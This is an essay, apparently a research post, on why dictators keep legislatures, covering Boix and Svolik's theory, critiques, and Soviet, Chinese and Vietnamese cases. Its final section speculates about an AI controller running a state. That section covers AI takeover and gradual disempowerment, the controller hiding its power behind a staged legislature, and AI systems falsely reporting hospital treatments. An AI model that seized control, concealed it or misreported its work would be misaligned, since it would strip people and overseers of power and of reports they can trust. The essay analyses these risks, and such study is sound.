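|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | Yes | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| Evenly matched | No | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Fragile | Yes | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Fragile | No | 80 | 48 (60%) |

A researcher who can't see the first column will find that 28 of the 100 rulers with legislatures lost power, compared with 52 of the 100 without, so legislatures will seem to cut the risk almost in half. Comparing rulers with similar coalitions would show no difference. Real researchers try to make such comparisons by controlling for things they can measure, such as income or oil exports, but no dataset records how evenly matched a dictator's allies were.

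The objection is awkward for Gandhi and Przeworski because they themselves argue that rulers create legislatures in response to the opposition's strength. The better such a theory predicts which rulers have a legislature, the fewer similar rulers without one there are to compare them with.

Pepinsky (2014), in *Authoritarianism*, also concludes that if institutions reflect political conflicts that differ from country to country, the same institution will do very different things in different regimes. Argentina's Legislative Advisory Commission could block the president, while Spain's Cortes mostly told Franco who disagreed with him. A dataset that records both simply as legislatures can produce an average effect that may not describe either of them.

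He wants political scientists to keep comparing countries. Legislatures and parties are at least visible, whereas the real lines of conflict inside a regime are hard to classify. People who know one country well can also easily exaggerate how unusual it is, and only comparison can show which of its features are incidental. He objects that research on institutions lacks a theory that makes sharp predictions about how and why they should matter.

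Pepinsky traces his scepticism to his fieldwork in Malaysia and Indonesia, where he started with policies and asked where they came from. When Nathan Jensen asked him for research on how legislatures there affected policy, he replied that he knew of none, "because that's not who makes policy". His post *Institutions, Authoritarianism, and Field Research* adds that dictatorships vary in more than survival and economic growth. They also differ in whether they murder their subjects, favour one ethnic group or hand work to criminal gangs, and he thinks we can learn little about any of this from their formal institutions.

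### Replies to the objection

Gandhi and Przeworski anticipated part of the problem. They assume that rulers with the wrong number of parties made a mistake, perhaps through bad information or overconfidence. If that were really true of the 20 rulers in the example above who had evenly matched allies but no legislature, comparing them with the 80 who chose a legislature would show the legislature's true effect.

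A sceptic could say that these rulers knew something the researchers didn't and chose correctly. Gandhi and Przeworski answer that they should then have survived as long as everyone else, and they didn't. This answer assumes that every ruler can have as many parties as he likes. But a general who is losing a civil war may know exactly what his opponents want and still be unable to hold an election. He has too few parties and soon loses power, without having misjudged anything. The answer also assumes that threats from the elite are independent of threats from outsiders, which seems doubtful, since a split in the army is likely to encourage an opposition.

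Another approach is to model influence in both directions, from legislatures to survival and from expected survival to legislatures. Wright and Escribà-Folch (2012), in *Authoritarian Institutions and Regime Survival*, did this and still found that regimes with legislatures were less likely to give way to a new dictatorship. Such a model relies on assumptions about how to separate the two influences, so it weakens Pepinsky's objection but doesn't eliminate it.

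Legislatures can have an effect even if rulers choose them for a reason, just as heating warms a house even though people install it because of the cold. In Boix and Svolik's model, the allies' strength makes a deal possible, but some rulers keep the deal only if an institution lets the allies check the accounts. A legislature could therefore result from the balance of power and also help to preserve it.

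Studying one country over time holds many things constant, but the balance of power often changes along with the institutions. Boix and Svolik point out that Mexico had more than 50 presidents in its first four decades of independence. In 1929 Plutarco Calles founded a national ruling party that brought the regime's factions under common rules. About a quarter of the army rebelled against it, and after Calles defeated them Mexico had no more insurrections of this kind. By Boix and Svolik's own account, though, an assassin had recently killed Álvaro Obregón, the dominant general, and nobody left was strong enough to seize power easily. Because this happened at almost the same time as the party's founding, we can't tell how much the party and the new balance of power each contributed to ending the insurrections.

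### Growth and the safety of investments

Expropriation, the seizure of private property by the state, is a more direct test than length of rule of whether a legislature restrains a ruler, because a ruler who can seize a factory at will is not very constrained even if he stays in power for a long time.

*Do Authoritarian Institutions Constrain?* (Wright 2008) distinguishes two kinds of legislature. Rulers who depend on domestic investment create binding legislatures, which make their promises not to confiscate property believable. Rulers who live off natural resources have less need to reassure investors and create non-binding legislatures to bribe and divide the opposition. Using data on 121 regimes between 1950 and 2002, Wright found that binding legislatures raised economic growth and domestic investment, while non-binding ones lowered growth.

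Distinguishing two kinds of legislature is better than treating them all alike, but Wright's explanation of their origins is again open to Pepinsky's objection. A ruler who needs private investment already has more reason to treat investors well than a ruler with oil does, and oil can affect growth in ways unrelated to the legislature.

If legislatures promote growth by constraining the ruler, people who invest in dictatorships should notice. Jensen, Malesky and Weymouth (2014) tested this in *Unbundling the Relationship between Authoritarian Legislatures and Political Risk*, using investor survey data and ratings from the political risk insurance industry, whose business is pricing the risk of expropriation. Few of the surveyed investors believed that these legislatures made investments safer, and more thought that they increased the risk of a change in policy. Having a multiparty legislature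 made no difference to a country's insurance rating.

Jensen and colleagues accept that legislatures are associated with growth but suggest a different reason, which is that legislatures protect investors from each other. Suppose the family that controls a company sells the company's best land to a cousin at a low price. The minority shareholders lose money, and a law that lets them challenge such sales would make people more willing to buy shares. The ruler can let deputies negotiate this law without giving up any power. Consistent with this explanation, countries with several parties in the legislature had stronger legal protection for minority shareholders.

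This seems to better explain how a legislature that can't stop the ruler could still lead to growth. The evidence is still a correlation, and a government that wants a modern stock market might introduce both shareholder laws and a more active parliament. The tests of expropriation also concerned foreign investors, whereas Wright's theory is about domestic ones. A local factory owner with a seat might be safer, as Yue Hou found in China, even if a foreign oil company is not.

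Legislatures can also appear to have no effect on average because opposite effects in different regimes cancel out. Matthew Wilson and Joseph Wright found that legislatures were associated with a lower risk of expropriation in non-personalist regimes and a higher risk in personalist ones. This fits the commitment theory fairly well, because under personalist rule the ruler's allies are too weak to use a legislature against him. But the theory doesn't explain why the risk would be higher than with no legislature. Personalist rulers may use the legislature to make seizures legal, or rulers who expect to seize property may want a legislature for show.

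### Which coups legislatures prevent

Researchers have also narrowed the claim that legislatures prevent coups. Jun Koga Sudduth and Nam Kyu Kim divided coups by what the plotters wanted. In a reshuffling coup, members of the ruling elite replace the leader but keep the regime, as Argentina's officers did in the early 1970s. In a regime-changing coup, the plotters throw out the whole ruling group and its rules, as officers did when they overthrew the monarchies of Egypt in 1952, Iraq in 1958 and Libya in 1969.

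Sudduth reports in *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won’t prevent your overthrow* that, between 1946 and 2010, ruling parties and legislatures made reshuffling coups less likely but had no effect on regime-changing ones. The estimate for regime-changing coups was precise enough to rule out an effect of any practical importance. These coups made up more than 62% of the total, so the institutions did not protect rulers against the more common kind.

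Sudduth's explanation for the insiders is close to Boix and Svolik's, but she adds that institutions let insiders deal with an incompetent leader without a dangerous plot. Officers who want to abolish the regime get nothing from its institutions and usually aren't allowed into them. A party can bring supporters onto the streets against a coup, but excluding potential plotters from the party also makes them angrier. Sudduth thinks these effects roughly cancel out.

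These figures make it hard to believe Boix and Svolik's eightfold estimate. Sudduth reports that legislatures existed in about 78% of years of authoritarian rule. If legislatures prevented every reshuffling coup but had no effect on other coups, all the reshuffling coups would have happened in the other 22% of years. Out of 100 coup attempts over 100 years, about 48 would then fall in the 78 years with a legislature and 52 in the 22 years without. Even on this very generous assumption, coups would be just under four times as frequent without a legislature. The comparison is rough, because Boix and Svolik counted only coups that removed a leader and covered fewer years. But the true effect on coups in general is probably much smaller than eightfold.

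The same results partly answer Pepinsky. If legislatures were merely a sign of a stable regime, we would expect fewer coups by both insiders and outsiders where they exist. A critic could respond that evenly matched insiders would produce the same pattern with or without a legislature, since they would deter each other but not officers outside the elite. The results therefore count against treating legislatures as a sign of general stability, but legislatures could still be a sign of balance within the elite.

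This result supports the commitment theory more than the co-optation theory, because the people who give up plotting are already inside the regime. It is harder to reconcile with Wright and Escribà-Folch's finding, since a successful regime-changing coup often installs a new dictatorship. Legislatures might prevent new dictatorships that arise in other ways, such as rebellion, or one of the two results may be wrong.

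### Long-lived rulers and long-lived regimes

Most of the evidence on tenure concerns individual leaders. It can't show whether a legislature helps the regime continue after a leader has gone, because a ruler can stay in power for decades without building anything that outlasts him.

Ezrow and Frantz found in *State Institutions and the Survival of Dictatorships* (2011) that regimes with parties and legislatures last longer and are better at surviving a change of leader. In *Constraining Dictatorship* (2020), Meng doubts that parties and legislatures are the reason. She compares Tanzania and Guinea, which both became one-party states after independence, with regular elections and a national assembly. Julius Nyerere retired as Tanzania's president in 1985 and handed over to a chosen successor. His party stayed in power through later changes of president. Ahmed Sékou Touré of Guinea died after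 heart surgery in 1984, before anyone had settled the succession. The army seized power, disbanded the party, dissolved the assembly and abolished the constitution.

Guinea's assembly met twice a year to approve whatever Sékou Touré sent it. Meng thinks the important difference was that Tanzania's rules and appointments gave power to people other than the president. Its constitution limited presidents to two terms and named the vice-president as successor, and its presidents kept experienced politicians in the main cabinet posts. Sékou Touré left the posts of prime minister and defence minister empty for more than half his time in office. Unlike an assembly of loyal deputies, a vice-president with his own following gives the elite somebody to unite behind if the president cheats them.

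Meng also argues that legislatures are too common to explain why some dictatorships are more stable than others. Between 1946 and 2008, authoritarian regimes had a legislature 85% of the time, yet 44% of their leadership changes were not peaceful. This is a good reason to think that merely having a legislature matters little. But the few legislatures with real influence could still matter a lot, and Meng accepts that some, including China's and Mexico's, did more than rubber-stamp laws.

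She also asks why any ruler would accept such constraints, since a ruler who already feels strong would seem to have little reason to. If so, weak rulers would be the ones who share power. They would be in more danger to begin with, so some comparisons could make institutions look less useful than they are. Estimates of the benefits of legislatures could therefore be too high or too low, depending on which rulers build them, though Pepinsky's objection is usually taken to mean that they are too high.

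### Measuring influence

Almost all of these studies record whether a legislature exists, or how many parties sit in it. Hecht (2025), in *The Legislative Power-Sharing in Non-Democracies Dataset*, instead estimates how much real influence each legislature has over policy and state resources. The dataset has 6,814 observations, one per non-democratic country per year from 1946 to 2023, and covers both hybrid and fully authoritarian regimes.

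Nobody can observe a legislature's influence directly, so Hecht uses a latent variable model, which combines several imperfect indicators into one score for each country and year. This is similar to judging a student's mathematical ability from several tests. A student who does well on most of them is probably good at mathematics, but mixed results make the judgement less certain. The model also gives each score a margin of error, which helps researchers avoid treating a small difference between two legislatures as real when it could easily be noise.

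According to *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival* (2025), there is still only limited evidence that legislatures stabilise dictatorships by helping leaders commit to sharing power. That seems a fair judgement of the earlier studies. The theory predicts that rulers will be safer where the legislature has real influence, and counting chambers can't test that properly.

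But better measurement alone won't answer Pepinsky's objection. A legislature probably has real influence only where the ruler's allies are strong enough to insist on it, so its influence should follow the balance of power even more closely than its existence does. To separate the legislature's effect from that of the balance of power, researchers need cases in which the allies grew weaker while the legislature's formal powers stayed the same.

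## What happens to legislatures when rulers need fewer allies

In the Soviet Union of the late 1930s, in China since 2012 and in Vietnam since 2024, one leader gained a great deal of power over his colleagues. None of the three leaders closed the legislature, and each country's constitution still described it as the highest organ of state power. If legislatures mainly protect bargains among elites, they should lose influence in such cases, and a ruler who no longer needs the bargain might close the legislature.

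### When dictators open and close legislatures

Boix and Svolik had no direct measure of how strong a ruler's allies were, so they used two stand-ins. One was how heavily a country's exports depended on a few products. A ruler who controls the only copper mine can pay subordinates out of its profits and needs less help from regional notables. The other was the Cold War, when money and weapons from Washington or Moscow could make up for weak support at home.

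Their 2009 draft separately estimates the chance that a country without a legislature will open one in a given year and the chance that a country with one will lose it. The table gives both estimates for an otherwise typical dictatorship.

| Yearly chance | Period | Diversified exports | A single export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a legislature | 1950–1990 | 13.1% | 3.6% |
| Opening a legislature | 1991–1999 | 20.8% | 6.9% |
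| Closing a legislature | 1950–1990 | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Closing a legislature | 1991–1999 | 0.3% | 0.8% |

If the Cold War figures held for ten years, the diversified country would have a 75% chance of opening a legislature, and the single-export country a 31% chance. Over the same period, the diversified country would have a 12% chance of closing an existing legislature, and the single-export country a 23% chance.

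The difference in openings is statistically significant, but the difference in closures is not. The closure result is a problem for Boix and Svolik's model, which predicts that rulers will abandon institutions when power shifts in their favour. The export figures show that rulers who probably need few allies are slow to create a legislature, but not that rulers will close an existing one once they no longer need their allies.

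The stand-ins have problems too. Oil should be the best example of wealth that a ruler can control without allies, but Boix and Svolik found no link between oil exports and legislatures, even when they left the broader export measure out of the analysis. When the Cold War ended, the supply of foreign support changed, but Western donors also began asking for elections, so some rulers may have opened a legislature to please donors and not because their allies had grown stronger. The end of the Cold War also had no statistically significant effect on openings in the version of the analysis behind the table, though it did in simpler versions.

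How a ruler came to power seems to matter more for closures. Dictators who took over in a coup or a civil war were more likely to close an existing legislature, while communist regimes tended to keep theirs. A general who has just seized power usually has many rivals and an assembly full of his predecessor's supporters. He may close it because he is insecure, which is nearly the opposite of the reason in the model.

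### Stalin's Politburo and the Supreme Soviet

The Politburo was a Communist Party committee, not a legislature, but the most powerful Soviet leaders made decisions together there. From 1919 until the purges of 1936–38, it generally followed formal rules on membership, agendas and voting. Boix and Svolik argue that these rules helped members notice when a leader was trying to get around them.

After the purges, Stalin's colleagues were too weak to remove him. The Politburo's rules hardly changed, but a smaller group now took the important decisions. It consisted of Stalin and four to eight others, depending on who was in favour. He decided when and where they met, often late at night, and nobody recorded what they agreed.

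Stalin's associates regained some independence in running their own parts of the state during the Second World War. As soon as the war ended, he attacked them personally to bring them back under control. Between 1950 and 1952, his health was failing and he was often away from Moscow. The rest of the group went on meeting without him as a bureau of the Council of Ministers, the Soviet government. The bureau had a fixed membership, agendas and committees, and it met 39 times in 1950, 38 times in 1951 and 42 times in 1952. After Stalin died in 1953, its rules became a basis for the revived Politburo.

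This is better evidence than the export figures, because Stalin's illness weakened him for reasons that had nothing to do with the institution. But his colleagues may have met regularly only because he had left them the work. The meetings didn't make anyone safe. In October 1950 the regime shot Nikolai Voznesensky, who had been a Politburo member and the head of economic planning until the previous year. Colleagues became a threat to the leader only after Stalin's death. They tried to remove Nikita Khrushchev in 1957, when some of them suspected he was planning to get rid of them, and succeeded in 1964.

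The Soviet Union's 1936 constitution meanwhile created a new legislature, the Supreme Soviet, which voters elected in December 1937, at the height of the purges. Each seat had one candidate, and the approved candidates officially received about 98% of the vote. The chamber met for a few days at a time and voted unanimously. Between sessions its standing body, the Presidium, issued decrees that the deputies later confirmed.

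The Politburo no longer served its function, although its rules remained in place, and the Supreme Soviet never had any real influence. The commitment theory explains the Politburo's decline fairly well, but it can't explain why Stalin set up a large new assembly just as he was destroying the people who might have bargained with him. The display theory can explain this, since staging a nationwide election with almost no visible dissent was impressive during a terror.

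### China under Xi Jinping

On 11 March 2018 China's congress voted by 2,958 to 2, with three abstentions and one invalid ballot, to end the limit of two consecutive terms for the state president. The limit had never applied to the more powerful posts of Party general secretary and chairman of the military commission. Xi Jinping could therefore have kept most of his power without the vote, but he still went through the congress to change the constitution.

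In the following years the congress lost some of the little independence it had. Kennedy, Reade and colleagues write in *The Completed Construction of the Xi Jinping System of Governance*, an analysis of the March 2023 session, that its committees once initiated some laws and held substantive hearings, and individual deputies sometimes promoted their own policies. They think those days are "long gone", and their clearest evidence is that votes against official reports have nearly disappeared.

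In an interview with Table.Briefings, Changhao Wei attributes the missing votes partly to the authorities now selecting deputies more for political loyalty. Under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, many deputies were unhappy with the justice system, and approval of the reports from the top court and prosecutors once fell to around 80%. Some of today's deputies may be just as unhappy but more afraid to show it. Either way, the leadership learns less from the vote than it used to.

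The congress also lost an event that had given the premier, the head of the government, a national audience. A leader who no longer shares power has little reason to keep giving his deputy that audience. Premiers had held a press conference at the end of every annual session since 1993, but in March 2024 the congress's spokesman announced that Li Qiang would not hold one that year or, barring special circumstances, for the rest of the term. The press conferences were carefully managed but could still produce surprises. At the 2020 press conference, Li Qiang's predecessor, Li Keqiang, said that 600 million Chinese people had a monthly income of only about 1,000 yuan, which was awkward for Xi's campaign to declare victory over extreme poverty.

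Lawmaking has changed less. Wei says bills still change before they pass, and the study of reversals in 45 cabinet bills covers a decade of Xi's rule. Wei's description is compatible with Kennedy and colleagues' verdict, because deputies could have stopped dissenting in public while ministries, provinces and experts kept arguing over drafts.

The Standing Committee also gives citizens a limited way to challenge local rules. Only the committee can review whether other legislation is constitutional. In 2024 citizens complained about a local government document that denied the minimum living allowance to anyone with a criminal record, and the committee ruled that this was unconstitutional. Wei adds that the committee won't vigorously enforce political rights such as free speech. This kind of review should suit a centralising ruler, since it restrains local officials but not him.

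### Vietnam under To Lam

Vietnam's Communist Party long tried to avoid giving one person too much power. It usually divided the posts of general secretary, president, prime minister and Assembly chairman among four people, an arrangement known as the "four pillars". To Lam, a former minister of public security, became general secretary in 2024 after the death of Nguyen Phu Trong. On 7 April 2026 all 495 deputies present elected him president as well, as Fatimah (2026), in *Vietnam elects Communist Party leader To Lam as president*, reports. The new prime minister, Le Minh Hung, then told the Assembly that the government would unite under the Party with To Lam "as its core", according to Asialink's *Can Vietnam's powerful new leadership deliver its development goals?*

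The comparison with Xi has limits. DW's *Is Vietnam becoming more like China?* (2026) notes that Trong also held both posts, from 2018 to 2021, and that To Lam had briefly done so before coming under pressure to give up the presidency. His colleagues could evidently still restrain him then. To Lam also hasn't removed senior generals on the scale Xi has.

To Lam has, however, reduced the number of people with a regional power base. His government cut more than 100,000 public jobs and merged Vietnam's 63 provinces into 34, partly to overcome "localism", according to CFR's *Vietnam's most important party congress in years entrenches repression*. It is unclear whether he now needs fewer allies. He has fewer provincial leaders to satisfy, but those who remain run larger provinces and may be harder to ignore.

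The mergers could also affect the provincial meetings that deputies hold before debates. In a March 2026 interview for the Assembly's own newspaper, Hong Nhung's *US Professor* (2026), Edmund Malesky called these meetings an important but underappreciated feature of the Assembly. The average delegation has grown from eight deputies to about 15, but it may have to reconcile places with different interests before it can make requests.

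#### The constitutional changes of 2025

Vietnam's leadership needed to amend the constitution to abolish the roughly 700 districts between the provinces and the communes. Nguyen (2025) reports in *Vietnam's 2025 Constitutional Reform* that most Assembly deputies supported the draft and discussed little except its wording. But several objected to a clause that would have ended the right of local people's councils to question the heads of courts and prosecutors' offices. The official reason for the clause was that the new regional courts would not correspond to any one council. One deputy replied that provincial courts would still exist, so provincial councils should still be able to question their heads.

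On 16 June 2025 all 470 deputies present approved the amendments. The draft had changed eight articles of the constitution, but the final version changed only five. *Một số nội dung quan trọng được Quốc hội xem xét* (Đoàn ĐBQH tỉnh Nghệ An, 2025), a report by the deputies from Nghe An province, lists them. The article on questioning is not among the five, so the drafters must have dropped the proposed change to it. The final version also confirmed that the central bodies of socio-political organisations, such as the trade unions, could propose bills, a right the draft would have reserved for the Fatherland Front.

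Nobody has shown that the deputies' objections caused these changes, and the drafters were also collecting comments from officials and the public. At most, the deputies won a concession that didn't threaten the reform. Still, the constitutional text was revised even though the leadership wanted it quickly, and a researcher who looked only at the unanimous vote would miss both the revision and the deputies' objections.

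#### Whether questioning has changed

Recent query sessions have been short. The one in June 2025 lasted a day and a half, according to the Assembly's resolution, *Nghị quyết về chất vấn tại Kỳ họp thứ 9* (Quốc hội 2025). For the session that began that autumn, the last before the election, the leadership planned no live questioning. Deputies would send in written questions and then debate a summary report, according to *The 10th session will not question and answer questions to Ministers* (Anh Huy 2025). The session had about 50 bills to get through, and deputies were to discuss them in groups to save time.

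Live questioning returned for one day, on 12 November 2026. Sixty-five deputies asked questions and seven joined in debate. Another 43 had signed up, but time ran out, and the chairman told them to submit their questions in writing, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Phiên chất vấn và trả lời chất vấn diễn ra sôi nổi* (2026). The prime minister also answered questions.

These figures are no evidence that deputies have become less willing to speak. In June 2025, 97 spoke, or about 65 a day, and in November 72 spoke in one day. The leadership has limited the time and chosen the subjects, which in November were finance and science. The chairman opened the session by saying that it showed the Assembly "accompanying" the government, according to VOV's *Phiên chất vấn thể hiện tinh thần Quốc hội đồng hành* (2026), and the 2025 resolution had used the same word. Three sessions are too few to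 establish a long-term decline, and a crowded timetable could reasonably explain the missing session. Paul Schuler's prediction that the Assembly would become less visible as the Party took direct control has so far proved only partly right.

The Assembly now does more lawmaking. It passed 51 laws in the 40-day session that ended in December 2025, according to VGP's *Major takeaways from National Assembly's 10th session* (2025). Malesky says in the interview that Party meetings set the general direction, while the Assembly works out the details and decides which ministries are responsible. A leader who is reorganising the whole state needs a lot of this work done, but the speed leaves deputies less time to find mistakes.

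Lam Duc Vu, a risk analyst in Vietnam, argues that a government promising growth of 10% a year needs some honest reporting on how its policies are working, even from a managed legislature. That may be true, but To Lam, a former security minister, has other ways to get this information. How much time he gives deputies to question ministers over the rest of the term should make it clearer whether he wants their help.

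### Two rulers who closed the chamber

Muammar Gaddafi and his fellow officers abolished Libya's parliament when they overthrew the monarchy in 1969, and a Revolutionary Command Council of 12 officers governed instead. Oil made up nearly all of the country's exports, so Libya was close to the single-export economy in Boix and Svolik's table. In 1975 some of the council's members plotted against Gaddafi, and the council lost about half its membership. A large new assembly, the General People's Congress, first met a few months later, in January 1976.

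For about six years, Libya fit the prediction that a ruler with a single valuable export will govern without a legislature. But Libya then got a legislature, at a time when Gaddafi had fewer powerful colleagues than before. As in the Soviet Union, the small body in which allies could have restrained the ruler declined, and a large one that posed little danger to him replaced it.

Alberto Fujimori won Peru's presidency in a democratic election in 1990, but his party had no majority in Congress. In April 1992 he closed Congress with the army's support. The United States and other donors suspended aid, and he soon promised an election for a new congress. His supporters won a majority that November, and the new congress wrote a constitution that let him run for a second consecutive term.

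Fujimori closed Congress because his opponents controlled it, not because he no longer needed allies, and he could do so because the army supported him. Foreign pressure helps explain why he replaced it so quickly, which supports the suspicion that donors contributed to the rise in legislatures after the Cold War. The new congress was also more useful to him than no congress, since it could rewrite the rule that would have ended his presidency.

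### Why most rulers keep a legislature

A ruler who can decide who sits in a legislature has little to gain from closing it. The deputies won't defeat him, and their halls and salaries cost little compared with an army. Truex's model implies that a ruler with little to fear from citizens will want a quieter legislature, but not necessarily a closed one. The Chinese congress has moved roughly in this direction.

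Boix and Svolik's model implies that closing an institution can also alarm the remaining members of the ruling coalition. A ruler who moves decisions elsewhere but leaves the rules in place, as Stalin did with the Politburo, gives them a less obvious warning. Avoiding alarm is a plausible motive for doing this, but Stalin may simply have had no reason to abolish a body that did what he wanted.

A legislature can also be useful to a ruler whose allies are weak. Xi and To Lam both used theirs to change the constitution, and both still need someone to settle disagreements between ministries over bills. The commitment theory therefore seems better at explaining how much influence a body has than whether it exists. It accounts for the Politburo's loss of influence and its partial recovery, but Stalin and Gaddafi both acquired large assemblies when, according to the theory, they had little reason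 to want one.

All of these rulers depended on other people. After the purges, Stalin's colleagues couldn't remove him, and only in that sense did he have enough power to rule alone, as Boix and Svolik write. He still needed police to make arrests, officials to run the factories and soldiers to defend the country. He could replace any one of them, and two successive heads of his secret police, Genrikh Yagoda and Nikolai Yezhov, were shot. But each time he had to appoint somebody else to a job that carried the same power.

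The army was harder to replace. The purges had removed much of its high command, and by 1940 the regime was releasing officers from prison because it needed them. One of them, Konstantin Rokossovsky, later commanded an army group at Stalingrad. Any army capable of defeating Germany would also, at least in principle, be capable of overthrowing Stalin.

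## What use an AI controller would have for a legislature

Stalin had to accept that danger because only people could fight for him. Suppose instead that an AI controller ran a state whose president, courts and legislature kept their powers on paper, and that other AI systems could do the work of its soldiers, officials and producers. No such state has existed, so any account of how the controller would treat the legislature must rest on theory. Political scientists also built their theories around human rulers, who grow old, enjoy money and fear prison, and an AI controller may do none of these. The theories should therefore apply best where they depend on what a ruler needs from other people.

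### Why AI might end rulers' dependence on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens fairly well mainly because they can't function without them. Citizens pay taxes, staff the ministries and fill the army, and most obey the law without being forced to. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator's soldiers can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government.

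AI could weaken all of these restraints even if no machine tries to seize power. If AI systems produce most of a country's wealth, the government can live off taxes on their profits and will lose little by neglecting everyone else. If the government can control them, automated police won't refuse orders and automated officials won't build a following. Politicians would still pass laws, but they would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean.

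*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar outcome, in which people keep their votes and formal authority but have lost the power that used to go with them. It adds that they might not be able to reverse this, because each time a system decides something without them, they lose some of the expertise and standing they would need to challenge it later.

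Oil states are the closest thing to evidence. A government that gets its revenue from oil has less need to tax its people, so it has less reason to make them productive. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) predict that governments that get their revenue from AI would neglect people even more, because an oil state still needs humans to run it and its oil may run out.

*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI models, makes this comparison too crudely and wrongly says that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's more careful comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both autocracies had resource revenues of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality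 was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and the president's small entourage kept the oil wealth to itself.

Neither ruler depended much on his people's labour, so labour is unlikely to explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog think how much such rulers spend on the public depends on the threats they see to their survival. If so, a controller that didn't need human workers might still treat people well as long as they could endanger it.

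### A ruler who uses AI and an AI that rules

Much of the writing on AI and dictatorship is about human rulers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who builds a police force and army of totally loyal drones and robots. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could let a small group seize power because the group would no longer need large numbers of soldiers and officials to cooperate.

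A ruler like this would need fewer people than Stalin did, but would probably still have to bargain with some, such as those who make the chips and train the models. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, suggests that China's AI industry may be producing a new elite whose success depends on its relationship with Xi Jinping. This would give him more freedom in dealing with the established elite. AI would then weaken one group of allies by creating another, which might eventually want guarantees of its own. Human rulers also die, and the people around them care a great deal about who takes over.

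AI agents might not be loyal, either. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because AI agents can break the law or undermine the regime but lack the loyalty, sense of honour and fear of punishment that strong states have used to control human agents. A comment under *AI-enabled coups* similarly argues that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and can't easily use humans to control it. According to a comment on *The Intelligence Curse*, AI that could run an entire economy would already be dangerously capable. A human dictator with an automated state could therefore become a figurehead, perhaps without noticing.

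Tom Davidson doubts that humanity as a whole would lose power in this way. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that if developers can get AI systems to do what people intend (alignment), power will probably end up with a small number of officials, executives and owners of capital. Truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were about to lose it, and they would have few enough rivals to make a deal with. He guesses that scenarios in which every human loses power despite aligned AI are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. On this view, an AI controller is mainly a worry if alignment fails.

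The controller might be many AI systems rather than a single one with a plan. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control to systems that each do roughly what their own institution requires. A legislature could then survive simply because none of these systems had a reason to abolish it. Theories about why rulers keep legislatures apply only to a controller that can weigh the disadvantages of keeping one against those of closing it.

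### What each theory needs

Rulers buy off opponents who could otherwise hurt them. In the earlier example, rebellion was worth 12 to a movement that had a one-in-five chance of gaining 100 and would otherwise lose 10. If automated police reduce the chance to one in fifty, rebellion is worth 0.02 × 100 − 0.98 × 10 = −7.8, and the ruler need not offer the movement anything.

Surveillance already seems to have had some of this effect in China. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that a dictator who can't tell dangerous opponents from harmless citizens has to keep a wide range of people content. Digital surveillance identifies the dangerous ones, so the dictator can arrest them and spend less on everybody else. Xu compared changes in Chinese counties that introduced surveillance systems with those in counties that had not yet done so, and found that surveillance led to more spending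 on public security, more arrests of activists and fewer public goods. The study didn't examine assemblies, but a local congress that exists to keep people content would presumably become less useful for the same reason.

Power-sharing requires allies who can punish the ruler. Boix and Svolik exclude from their analysis rulers whose share of power, λ, exceeds κ, the share needed to govern, because such rulers have no allies to bargain with.

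We can picture automation as a rise in λ. Suppose κ is still 0.6 and an AI controller starts with a share of 0.2, so it needs human allies worth 0.4. An automated army raises its share to 0.45. That leaves all the humans together with 0.55, which is too little to govern, so they can't replace the controller. But it still needs people worth 0.15 to keep the state running, and they could halt the government by refusing to work. Automated ministries and factories then raise the controller's share to 0.65, and it no longer needs anyone. The threat of replacement, which sustains the bargain in the model, therefore disappears before the controller stops needing human help.

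Giving people votes might not make the controller's promises much more believable. Meng and colleagues describe a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which a rich elite faces occasional unrest among the poor. The elite can't credibly promise to keep redistributing wealth once the unrest has passed, so it extends the vote. The poor can then win elections and redistribute every year, even when they are in no position to revolt. The promise is believable because the elite can stop them only with a coup, and coups are costly. A controller with no human soldiers to persuade could take the vote away much more easily.

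A legislature's value as a source of information is harder to assess, because a controller would have many other ways to get it. It could read people's messages, follow their purchases and question millions of them in a day. But people who know that a machine is reading will be careful about what they write, and a controller they feared could end up as badly informed as Ceauşescu despite having more data. They might tell a deputy they had known for years about a complaint they would hide from a machine, but only if they trusted the deputy to pass it on without their names. A township council seems much more likely to earn that trust than a national chamber.

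Human deputies might be more useful for checking on the controller's subordinates. Suppose the AI systems running hospitals learn to report successful treatments that never took place. The controller would have much the same problem as a ruler with dishonest governors, but the patients would know that the treatments had not happened. A deputy could raise their complaints in a committee, though a telephone line for patients might work just as well.

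A display of strength is useful to a ruler only if it reaches people whose behaviour matters to the ruler. In China, those people include officials who might otherwise join a plot. A controller with automated ministries has no such officials to discourage, and citizens who can see armed drones overhead already know that resistance is dangerous without seeing a vote of 2,759 to 1. A display would still be useful if the controller relied on people to obey rules voluntarily, which usually takes fewer resources than forcing them. Schuler's survey experiment in Vietnam suggests that an assembly that looks active and competitive could encourage such obedience.

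A controller that wanted to hide its power in a former democracy would have to keep the legislature behaving as it always had, with close votes, a noisy opposition and occasional government defeats on matters the controller didn't care about. Such a legislature could look very different from the Chinese congress, because a sudden run of unanimous votes would make people suspicious.

Legislatures also keep the law running without interruption, a use that the four theories cover less fully. Judges, bankers and officials act on enacted law, and many of them check only that the right body passed it in the right way. A controller that kept the legislature could change what thousands of people did by changing a statute, without persuading or threatening each of them. If it closed the legislature, they would have to ask whose orders they were now following.

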